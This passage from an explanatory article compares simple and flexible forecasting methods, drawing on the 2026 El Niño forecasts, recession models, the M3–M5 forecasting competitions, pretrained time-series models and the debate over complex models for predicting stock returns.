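The links stayed below the threshold in 2025, so the method forecast no El Niño. Of 35 such forecasts since 1981, 32 had been right, which gives this one a 91.4% probability of being right. The second method measures how irregular temperatures are within the Niño3.4 region and uses that in a linear regression to predict the following year's peak strength. It gave a 71.4% probability of an El Niño and predicted a peak of 0.84 ± 0.36°C.

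The two methods had disagreed in this way six times before, and an El Niño had followed twice. Ludescher and colleagues combined them with Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(2 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 37.5%

Most other forecasters gave higher odds. IRI's *February 2026 Quick Look* (2026) averaged dynamical and statistical models and put the chance of El Niño at 58–61% from May–July onwards. For May–July, WMO (2026) reported about 40% from dynamical models, with neutral conditions still more likely. Both warned about the spring predictability barrier. By 20 April, warm water had spread below the surface right across the Pacific, and IRI's *April 2026 Quick Look* (2026) put the chance of El Niño at 88–94% for every season from May–July.

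The Wyrtki-CSLIM, the seasonal linear model that uses sea level and global temperature patterns, also forecast a strong event from April's conditions. Matthew Widlansky, one of its developers, told the University of Hawaiʻi that it predicted a stronger El Niño than most other statistical models did, in line with the dynamical models. The University of Wisconsin's climate research centre, CCR, published an April forecast with a more than 80% chance that Niño3.4 would exceed 2°C around the end of the year.

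The dynamical models soon predicted a very strong El Niño as well. *How likely is a super...*, a website that tracks forecasts of the event, lists a median of +2.68°C for November from ECMWF's 1 May run. Turner's *Coming El Niño could be the strongest ever recorded, new forecast predicts* (2026) reported that ECMWF's June update pointed to the strongest El Niño ever measured. In IRI's *June 2026 Quick Look* (2026), most of the 15 dynamical models predicted more than 2°C of warming by July–September, while the nine statistical models predicted somewhat less.

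| Issued or started | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February | Climate network | 8.6% chance that an El Niño would start in 2026 |
| February | Irregularity of temperatures | 71.4% chance, peak of 0.84 ± 0.36°C |
| February | The two combined | 37.5% chance |
| February | Dynamical models (WMO) | About 40% chance in May–July |
| February | Dynamical and statistical models (IRI) | 58–61% chance from May–July |
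| April | Dynamical and statistical models (IRI) | 88–94% chance from May–July |
| April | Wyrtki-CSLIM (US CLIVAR) | Up to 3°C towards the end of the year |
| April | Wisconsin model (CCR) | More than 80% chance of exceeding 2°C between October and January |
| May | ECMWF's dynamical model | Median of +2.68°C for November |
| June | 24 dynamical and statistical models (IRI) | 13 models at 2°C or more in September–November |

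The traditional Niño3.4 index rose from +0.03°C in March to +0.94°C in May and, according to IRI, averaged +2.03°C in June–August. IRI's *October 2026 Quick Look* (2026) gives +2.46°C for July–September, +2.84°C for September, and +3.3°C for the week centred on 14 October. In early December, WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) called this El Niño the strongest since modern records began in 1950.

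Whether it set a record depends on the index. On the relative index, which subtracts the warming of the whole tropics, the August–October average was 2.0°C, below the three-month average of at least 2.5°C that the Climate Prediction Center requires for a record. In October the Center gave an 83% chance of reaching that threshold in October–December, but by mid-November the chance had fallen to about 60%. WMO expects the peak in December or January. The next turning point, from strengthening to weakening, was therefore still uncertain only weeks before it was expected.

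### What one event can show

The Wyrtki-CSLIM, which has no nonlinear terms, forecast an El Niño of about the right strength from only slightly warm conditions. This one event is enough to disprove the claim that linear models cannot predict such a turn. As in the worked example, the model could predict it because the stored heat was already visible while the surface was still close to normal.

A single event can also show that a forecast was too certain. The July–September average alone was 4.5 standard deviations above the peak that Ludescher and colleagues predicted, based on their stated uncertainty. If the errors were normally distributed, the chance of a gap that large would be about 3 in a million. Their method had linked irregularity to strength using only the few El Niños it had previously predicted correctly, so the uncertainty range was almost certainly too narrow.

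The failure of the climate network is less decisive. It had made 13 correct real-time forecasts out of 14, and a rule that is right 91.4% of the time will sometimes be wrong. However, never forecasting an onset would have been right 73% of the time over 1981–2025. Some of the method's apparent reliability also comes from a later change to the rule. The original rule raised 13 alarms in those years, and nine were correct. A stricter version removes all four false alarms, but three of them had already happened when it was introduced in December 2022.

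When Ludescher and colleagues applied the network to a different reconstruction of past temperatures, its link strength only just crossed the lowest of several possible thresholds at the end of 2025. Its forecast for 2026 therefore depended partly on the choice of dataset. Over 1950–2025, with thresholds fitted to the whole record, this version correctly predicted 13 El Niños, missed 11 and gave three false alarms.

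One event is not enough to rank forecasters who gave different but reasonable probabilities. For the start of an El Niño in 2026, a forecast of 37.5% gets a Brier score of 0.39 and a forecast of 60% gets 0.16, which is better because lower scores are better. But a forecaster who says 100% every year would have scored a perfect 0. With 12 El Niños in 45 years, that forecaster would average 0.73, much worse than the 0.20 from always forecasting the long-term frequency of 27%. Scoring quiet years matters especially for spring forecasts, because even confident spring forecasts of El Niño often fail.

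Luck also affected the strength of the event. The Climate Prediction Center lists eastward pulses of warm water in December, January, March and June. Such pulses usually follow a weakening of the trade winds. The heat below the surface decreased from late April to late May, then increased again until late July. A forecast made in April could not have accounted for the June winds, and without them the same forecast of 3°C might have been much too high.

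We also can't tell from the 2026 forecasts whether neural networks did better than linear models, because IRI's summaries group both under "statistical". XRO allows a cleaner test. Its developers fitted it to 1982–2022 and run it 1,000 times a month with different random noise, according to *XRO ENSO Forecasts*. Starting it from April 2026 with and without its nonlinear terms, and refitting the linear part each time, would show whether those terms improved the forecast of this event. The months after the peak should be even more informative, because the nonlinear terms should be best at predicting a rapid change to La Niña.

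### Recessions

Economists have a similar problem with even fewer cases, since the United States had eight recessions between 1969 and 2020. A standard benchmark for forecasting them is the yield curve, measured as the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates on government debt. Long-term rates are normally higher, but they often fall below short-term ones before a recession.

A probit model turns this difference into a probability:

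P(recession) = Φ(a + b × spread)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. With made-up but plausible coefficients a = −0.5 and b = −0.6, a spread of +2 percentage points gives a 4% chance of a recession over the next year. A spread of zero gives 31%, and a spread of −1.5 gives 66%. The probability follows a curve, but the model is the yes-or-no counterpart of a linear regression, with only two numbers to estimate.

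Economics gives good reason to expect nonlinear relations. A fall in house prices, for example, may do little harm when households and banks have low debts, but cause a severe slump when their debts are high. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2022), in *How Is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, found evidence for effects of this kind. They forecast five US series, including industrial production and unemployment, from one month to two years ahead, and separated the effect of nonlinearity from the effects of other features of machine learning, such as regularisation and how a model's settings are chosen.

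Nonlinearity brought the most important gains, mainly through kernel methods and random forests, and these gains were associated with high uncertainty, financial stress and collapses in house prices. This is the strongest evidence that flexible models are worth using when conditions change, because the experiments compared models that differed in one feature at a time.

A model could forecast growth more accurately during a crisis without predicting when the crisis will start, because its advantage could come after the first signs of stress appear. The test years, 1980–2017, also contain only five US recessions, and only the 2007–09 recession included a nationwide collapse in house prices and a banking crisis. If much of the gain comes from that recession, the evidence is effectively close to a single case.

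Puglia and Tucker (2020) tested recession forecasts directly in *Machine Learning, the Treasury Yield Curve and Recession Forecasting*, a Federal Reserve study. They compared a probit with random forests, two kinds of boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, using the yield curve and other financial and economic data. The ranking depended on how they tested the models:

| Validation method | Ranking, best first |
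|---|---|
| Standard k-fold cross-validation | Tree methods, neural networks, probit |
| A method that prevents the models from seeing the future | Probit, neural networks, tree methods |

K-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on each of k parts of the record in turn, can leak information in the same way as the shuffled tests on monthly Niño3.4. Recessions last for many months, so a tree, unlike a probit with a few coefficients, can identify an episode from neighbouring months in the training data without having learned how recessions begin.

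Goulet Coulombe and colleagues nevertheless recommend k-fold cross-validation, but they used it only to choose settings within the training data, then measured accuracy on later years. Their recommendation is compatible with the results of Puglia and Tucker, who show the problems that can arise when the same procedure provides the final estimate of accuracy.

The labels used to train a recession model also arrive late. The committee that dates US recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. A forecaster who trained a model in mid-2008 would not have had those months labelled as a recession, but a hindcast using today's labels would.

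### Are the extra hits worth the false alarms?

Simple models raise false alarms too. US short-term interest rates stayed above long-term ones, a common recession signal, throughout 2023 and for most of 2024, but no recession began in either year. A flexible model that also used household debt or the strength of the labour market might have avoided this mistake. With only eight earlier recessions to learn from, it might equally have learned the wrong exception to the rule.

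Suppose a recession starts in one year out of seven. A simple model predicts 70% of them and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. A flexible model predicts 85%, with false alarms in 20%. Over 100 years, they would do as follows:

| | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Recessions predicted, out of 14 | 10 | 12 |
| False alarms | 9 | 17 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 54% | 41% |

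The flexible model predicts about two more recessions than the simple model but raises nearly nine more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile only if missing a recession is more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm. The simple model might also predict the extra recessions if its threshold were lowered, so a fair comparison would set both models to the same false-alarm rate.

Eight recessions are too few to show whether flexible models predict turning points better, since hit rates of 70% and 85% differ by only about one recession. For El Niño, using heat content and the state of other oceans as predictors has so far improved forecasts of turning points more than using flexible models has. In economics, the evidence for nonlinear models is stronger during financial stress, but the probit model predicted recessions better once the test excluded future data.

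## What do economics, finance and business forecasting show?

Economists and businesses also forecast from short records, but they have many more of them. Climate researchers have only one Pacific on which to compare models, while researchers who study sales or industrial output can repeat a comparison on thousands of series, so their results depend much less on luck.

### One series at a time

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, compared eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from M3, a forecasting competition whose results appeared in 2000. The series averaged about ten years of data. The researchers fitted each method to one series at a time and held back the last 18 months of each series for testing.

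Most of the statistical methods were versions of exponential smoothing, which computes each forecast as a weighted average of past values. The weights shrink by the same factor with each step back in time, for example 0.3, 0.21, 0.147. Another method, ARIMA, uses a weighted sum of past values and past forecast errors.

The main score, sMAPE, divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 90 for an outcome of 110 has an error of 20/100 = 20%. The table compares this error one month ahead with each method's squared error on the data used to fit it:

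| Method | Squared error on past data (%) | Forecast error (sMAPE, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value, adjusted for the season | 3.66 | 8.58 |
| ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19 |
| Exponential smoothing (automatic choice of version) | 2.30 | 7.12 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.11 | 8.17 |
| Gaussian process (a kernel method) | 2.09 | 9.14 |
| Regression tree | 1.74 | 10.28 |

The flexible methods fitted past data better but forecast worse, as overfitting theory predicts. Repeating the latest value, adjusted for the season, beat half of the machine-learning methods. The simple methods also did better over the full 18 months, but the size of the gap depended on the error measure. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) was 12.1% for the best network and 10.9% for the best statistical method. The two were much closer on a second measure, which divides the error by that of a simple seasonal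 forecast. The network scored 0.93 and the statistical method 0.89.

### Does the ranking depend on the length of the series?

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, argued that the result came from using short series, none with more than 144 observations. They collected 90 series from many fields and cut each to 1,000 observations. They fitted five statistical and five machine-learning methods to the first 18 values of each series and forecast the next value. They then added the observed value to the training data and repeated the process to the end of the series, ranking the methods by accuracy at each training length.

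For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods did better on records of up to about 144 observations, and the machine-learning methods did better on longer ones. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning methods caught up with the statistical methods but did not outperform them. ARIMA had the best average rank in that test.

One of the five "machine-learning" methods was a penalised linear regression, which ranked third for forecasts 18 steps ahead. The most accurate method one step ahead, a rule-based model, is also partly linear because it fits separate linear regressions to different parts of the data. Cerqueira and colleagues tested no neural networks.

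The threshold of 144 observations won't apply to every series, because series differ in how noisy they are and how strongly successive values are related. Still, the comparison is not encouraging for seasonal forecasters. A rainfall record of 75 winters has far fewer than 144 observations. The Niño3.4 record has 920 months, but forecasters want to predict many months ahead, and at that range longer records did not make the flexible methods more accurate than the simpler ones.

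### Pooling changed the outcome

The next competition, M4, had 100,000 series. None of its six pure machine-learning entries beat a benchmark that averaged three versions of exponential smoothing. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical forecasts. The winning method, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, had an error almost 10% lower than the benchmark's. It combined exponential smoothing, fitted to each series, with a neural network trained on many series together.

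Training one model on many series is called pooling, or cross-learning. A network trained on a single ten-year monthly series has about 120 observations from which to learn how trends flatten out, while a pooled network can learn this from thousands of series. The runner-up also used pooling, with a machine-learning model that set the weight of each of several statistical forecasts.

Series length also mattered in the M4 competition. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) reports that on the hourly series, which are long, simple machine-learning methods beat the statistical ones and came close to the winner.

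Entries based on trees, especially boosted trees, dominated the top ranks of the M5 competition, according to *Forecasting with trees* (2021). The task, described in *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022), was to forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales, including 30,490 for individual products in individual stores. Entrants could also use prices, promotions and holidays as predictors. About five years of daily sales for the individual products gives tens of millions of observations. A tree can learn how a price cut before a holiday affects sales because the data contain many thousands of such cases.

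A later study tested pooling on the same 1,045 monthly series as before. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, trained four kinds of deep network on all the series together, 50 copies of each, and took the median of the 200 forecasts. The table shows the errors (sMAPE, in %):

| Method | 1 month ahead | 18 months ahead | Average over 18 months |
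|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 8.24 | 15.63 | 11.17 |
| Exponential smoothing and ARIMA, combined | 7.91 | 15.07 | 10.97 |
| Bayesian neural network, one series at a time | 7.92 | 16.82 | 12.09 |
| Best pooled network type (50 copies) | 8.05 | 15.16 | 11.25 |
| All 200 pooled networks | 8.55 | 13.81 | 10.41 |

Pooling made the networks competitive, but none of the four types beat exponential smoothing on this average. Only the combination of all four did, and it took two weeks to compute, compared with 78 minutes for the statistical combination. Smaller combinations may be enough. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) found that averaging two or three pooled models was often nearly as accurate as using more on two large sets of retail data.

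The networks were less accurate than the usual statistical methods one month ahead but more accurate 18 months ahead. The researchers suspected that this was because the statistical methods are fitted to minimise the error one month ahead. To test this, they fitted exponential smoothing with a trend to minimise the error over all 18 months, which made its later forecasts more accurate and its earlier ones less accurate. Part of the networks' advantage at long leads may therefore come from how they were trained rather than from their flexibility, and a simple model could gain some of it if fitted for the lead that matters.

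The researchers also pooled a linear regression, which helps to separate pooling from flexibility. On all 3,003 series in M3, the errors were:

| Method | Yearly series | Monthly series | All series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value, adjusted for the season | 17.9 | 16.9 | 15.5 |
| Exponential smoothing and ARIMA, combined | 16.5 | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| Pooled linear regression | 16.7 | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| Pooled deep networks, combined | 15.3 | 13.1 | 12.3 |

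Here a flexible model clearly beat a linear one trained on the same series. The comparison is not quite fair, because the regression was trained only to forecast one step ahead and then used its own forecasts as inputs for later steps. But the networks also did well on the yearly series, which are the shortest, so a flexible model can sometimes work well with short records if many similar ones are available.

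### Linear models against transformers

A related dispute began in 2023, when Zeng and colleagues compared transformers with a simple model called DLinear on standard forecasting data sets. DLinear splits the recent past into a smooth trend and a remainder, forecasts each as a weighted sum of its past values, and adds the two forecasts. It beat the transformers of the time, which had far more parameters.

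Newer models of both kinds have since overtaken it. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *vLinear*, report these mean squared errors, averaged over four forecast lengths, on data scaled to have similar variance:

| Data | vLinear | DLinear | iTransformer | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment temperature (ETTh2) | 0.358 | 0.559 | 0.383 | 0.384 |
| Electricity use | 0.153 | 0.212 | 0.178 | 0.208 |
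| Exchange rates | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.360 | 0.367 |

The last two columns show results for transformers. They are now more accurate than DLinear on the first two data sets, but DLinear is still more accurate on exchange rates, which are notoriously hard to predict. When the signal is weak, as with seasonal rainfall, a flexible model has little to learn.

The best model in the table, vLinear, is nonlinear despite its name. It replaces the transformer's method of combining series with a single weighted average, then passes the result through small neural networks. Its success suggests that much of a transformer's complexity is unnecessary, but not that the relations are linear. Each data set also contains many thousands of observations, so the results can't show which model would do best with 40 seasons.

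### Pretrained time-series models

Models pretrained on other time series, which may help when climate records are short, have been tested more on business and energy data than on climate data. Many of them split a series into patches of, say, 32 time steps and learn how one patch tends to follow from others.

Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026), in *FETS Benchmark*, tested such models on 54 sets of energy data, including electricity demand, prices and heating. The table shows the median error relative to the scale of each series:

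| Model | Training on the target series | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | None | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2 | None | 0.474 |
| Boosted trees | Full history | 0.611 |
| Random forest | Full history | 0.696 |

Chronos-2's median error was 23% lower than that of boosted trees tuned for each task. This is strong evidence that knowledge from other series can replace training data. Both rivals were tree methods, so the benchmark does not show how much worse a good linear regression would have done. Pretrained models also do not always win. Obermeier and colleagues cite a study of electricity prices in five European markets in which models trained for the task beat every pretrained one, although the pretrained models did not receive other predictors such as weather.

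The benchmark focuses on short-term forecasts for running power systems, not on forecasts from records with a few dozen cases. Obermeier and colleagues varied how much recent history the models received and found that accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain length. But even a short extract from an hourly series contains several daily cycles, which are common in a pretrained model's training data. A record of 40 winters would fill little more than one patch of 32 steps, and it has no regular cycle.

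### Nonlinear features in a linear regression

Electricity demand depends nonlinearly on temperature, since both cold and hot weather raise it. The effect is also delayed, because buildings take time to warm and cool. Forecasters often handle the delay by smoothing the temperature series before fitting a model. *Sliding-Window Signatures as Features for Time Series Forecasting* (Drobac, Brégère and colleagues, 2025) generates such features automatically and then fits an ordinary ridge regression.

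Their features, called signatures, describe how the predictors moved over a recent window. The simplest ones are the total change in each predictor. The next ones describe pairs. For predictors A and B, one feature adds up every change in B, multiplied by how far A had already moved at that point. If both rise by 1 during the window, the feature is:

- 1 if A rises first and B follows
- 0.5 if they rise together at a steady rate
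- 0 if B rises first

The total changes are the same in all three cases, so a regression on those totals alone could not distinguish them. Further features capture three or more changes in order. With enough features, a weighted sum of them can approximate any continuous function of the recent path as closely as desired, at least while the predictors stay within fixed limits.

Drobac and colleagues describe their demand forecasts as competitive with recent neural networks in their summary, but as better in their introduction. Either way, a linear regression can match a deep network when the regression's features already contain the nonlinearity.

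For a climate forecaster, the difficulty is the number of features. With d series, including time itself, and features that involve up to N changes, the regression has

(d^(N+1) − 1)/(d − 1)

coefficients. Four predictors plus time, with up to three changes, give 156. That is manageable with years of electricity data but would require a very strong penalty with 40 seasons. A forecaster who has a physical reason to think that order matters, for example that stored heat must build up before the winds weaken, could add that one feature alone.

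### More parameters than observations

The boldest claim that flexible models can work with short records comes from finance. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that models with more parameters than observations predict stock returns better than simple ones. In one example, the model has 12,000 features and trains on only 12 months of data.

It starts with 15 predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices and the previous month's return. Write x for the list of predictors and draw a list of random weights, ω. This gives two features:

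cos(2ω·x) and sin(2ω·x)

where ω·x is the weighted sum of the predictors. Repeating this with 6,000 random lists gives 12,000 features. As in an echo state network, the random weights stay fixed and ridge regression estimates only the coefficients of the features. The forecast then determines how much to invest in the stock market the following month.

The forecast error of ordinary least squares rises sharply as the number of features p approaches the number of cases n, as its formula implies, but it can fall again once p exceeds n. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the training data exactly, and ridge regression with a penalty close to zero picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Adding features allows an exact fit with smaller coefficients. For example, if a model must fit a single past outcome of 1 using one feature equal to 1, the coefficient must be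 1. With 100 such features, each coefficient can be 0.01, and the sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.01.

If the features are independent, normally distributed and useless, the expected squared error for p > n + 1 is

σ² × (1 + n/(p − n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 12 months of data, this and the earlier formula for fewer features than cases give:

| Features | 3 | 10 | 14 | 24 | 120 | 12,000 |
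|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to σ² | 1.38 | 11 | 13 | 2.09 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The error falls after the peak even though the features have no predictive value. With 12,000 of them, the forecast is almost always close to zero, which makes it harmless but uninformative. A falling error is therefore not enough to show that complexity helps, because the model must also beat the long-term average.

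Malamud and colleagues have a stronger argument than this simple case suggests. If the true relation is complicated, more features allow a closer approximation to it, while the penalty limits the variance. Their model also made money in historical tests. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2021), in the working paper of the same title, attributed much of the gain to the model's ability to predict recessions.

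### A momentum rule in disguise?

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the model learns almost nothing from its 12 months of data. When there are more features than cases, the forecast is always a weighted sum of the past outcomes:

forecast = w₁ × (latest return) + w₂ × (return a month earlier) + … + w₁₂ × (oldest return)

The weights on past returns depend only on the predictors. With thousands of random features, they reflect how similar each past month is to the present one, much as in the kernel analog forecasts of El Niño. With only 12 past months of data, the most similar month is usually the latest, because most of the predictors change slowly. Recent returns therefore get the most weight, and the result is a momentum strategy, which bets that recent gains will continue. When the predictors vary more, all the past months are less similar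 to the present one and the bets become smaller.

Nagel wrote down a simple rule that does much the same. It gives the 12 past returns weights that decline in equal steps from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, then divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. The table compares the strategies by information ratio, which is the average return beyond what exposure to the market explains, divided by its variability:

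| Strategy | Information ratio | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 random features | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| Kernel on the 15 predictors | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| Simple momentum rule | 0.39 | 3.7 |

The complex model's extra return fell by about two-thirds and was no longer significant after controlling for the simple rule. Nagel designed the rule after studying the model's behaviour on the same data, so the rule's higher ratio doesn't show that an investor would have found it in advance.

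His next test, which avoids this weakness, altered the returns so that losses tended to follow gains. A model that learned from the data should have begun to bet on reversals, but this one kept betting on momentum and lost money relative to the market benchmark. In another test, he removed most of the predictive information from the 15 predictors while preserving how slowly they changed and when they were volatile. The strategy earned nearly the same extra return as before. Nagel likewise attributes the strategy's apparent skill at predicting recessions to its cutting bets whenever the predictors become volatile, which tends to happen before recessions.

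*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the model with a plain average of the training returns. Even with no explicit penalty, the returns of the model's strategy had correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 with those of the strategy based on the average. The two critiques are compatible, since an average of the past 12 months' returns is a simple momentum forecast.

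Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the recent challenges have little bearing on their theory or results. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, its number of parameters, from its effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly it is regularised. One critic, Buncic, found that larger models lost their advantage when he averaged the forecasts from many random draws before scoring them. According to Nagel's summary, Malamud and Kelly respond that an average of many simple models is effectively a complex model, so the comparison does not favour simplicity.

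That is a fair answer to Buncic, but it does not explain why the model traded in the wrong direction on the altered returns. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) offers a more promising defence of the general idea. It uses the same kind of random features to estimate a lower bound on how predictable returns are, allowing for what a model cannot learn from limited data. Returns may therefore be more predictable than forecasts suggest, but 12 months would still be too short to learn the pattern.

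### What climate forecasters can borrow

Shrinkage applies directly to seasonal forecasting, but the finance example shows why a climate researcher should compare a heavily penalised model with damped persistence and the long-term average, since the model may only be reproducing one of them. This is less of a concern for Wang and colleagues' kernel forecasts of El Niño, which used 128 years of data instead of 12 months.

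Nagel's altered returns suggest a check for any flexible climate model. A researcher could simulate a Pacific in which stored heat leads to cooling instead of warming, retrain the model on a record of realistic length, and see whether its forecasts change direction. If they don't, the model's skill on the real record comes from its design rather than from what it has learned.

Pooling carries over only in part. Retail series provide thousands of partly separate examples, while neighbouring places share the same weather and all places share the same El Niños. Suppose a forecaster pools m locations to estimate one common response to El Niño, and the noise at any two locations has a correlation of c. By the earlier formula for averaging correlated trees, the pooled data are worth about

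1/(c + (1 − c)/m)

independent locations. With 1,000 locations and c = 0.01, that is 91. With c = 0.3, it is only 3.3, and adding more locations would hardly raise it. Pooling can still steady a regional rainfall regression, but it cannot supply more El Niños.

The competitions also focused on series forecast mainly from their own past values, whereas good seasonal forecasts depend on other variables, such as heat content. The review *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* reports that statistical models still seem to dominate in areas the competitions mostly left out, including forecasts of several related variables.
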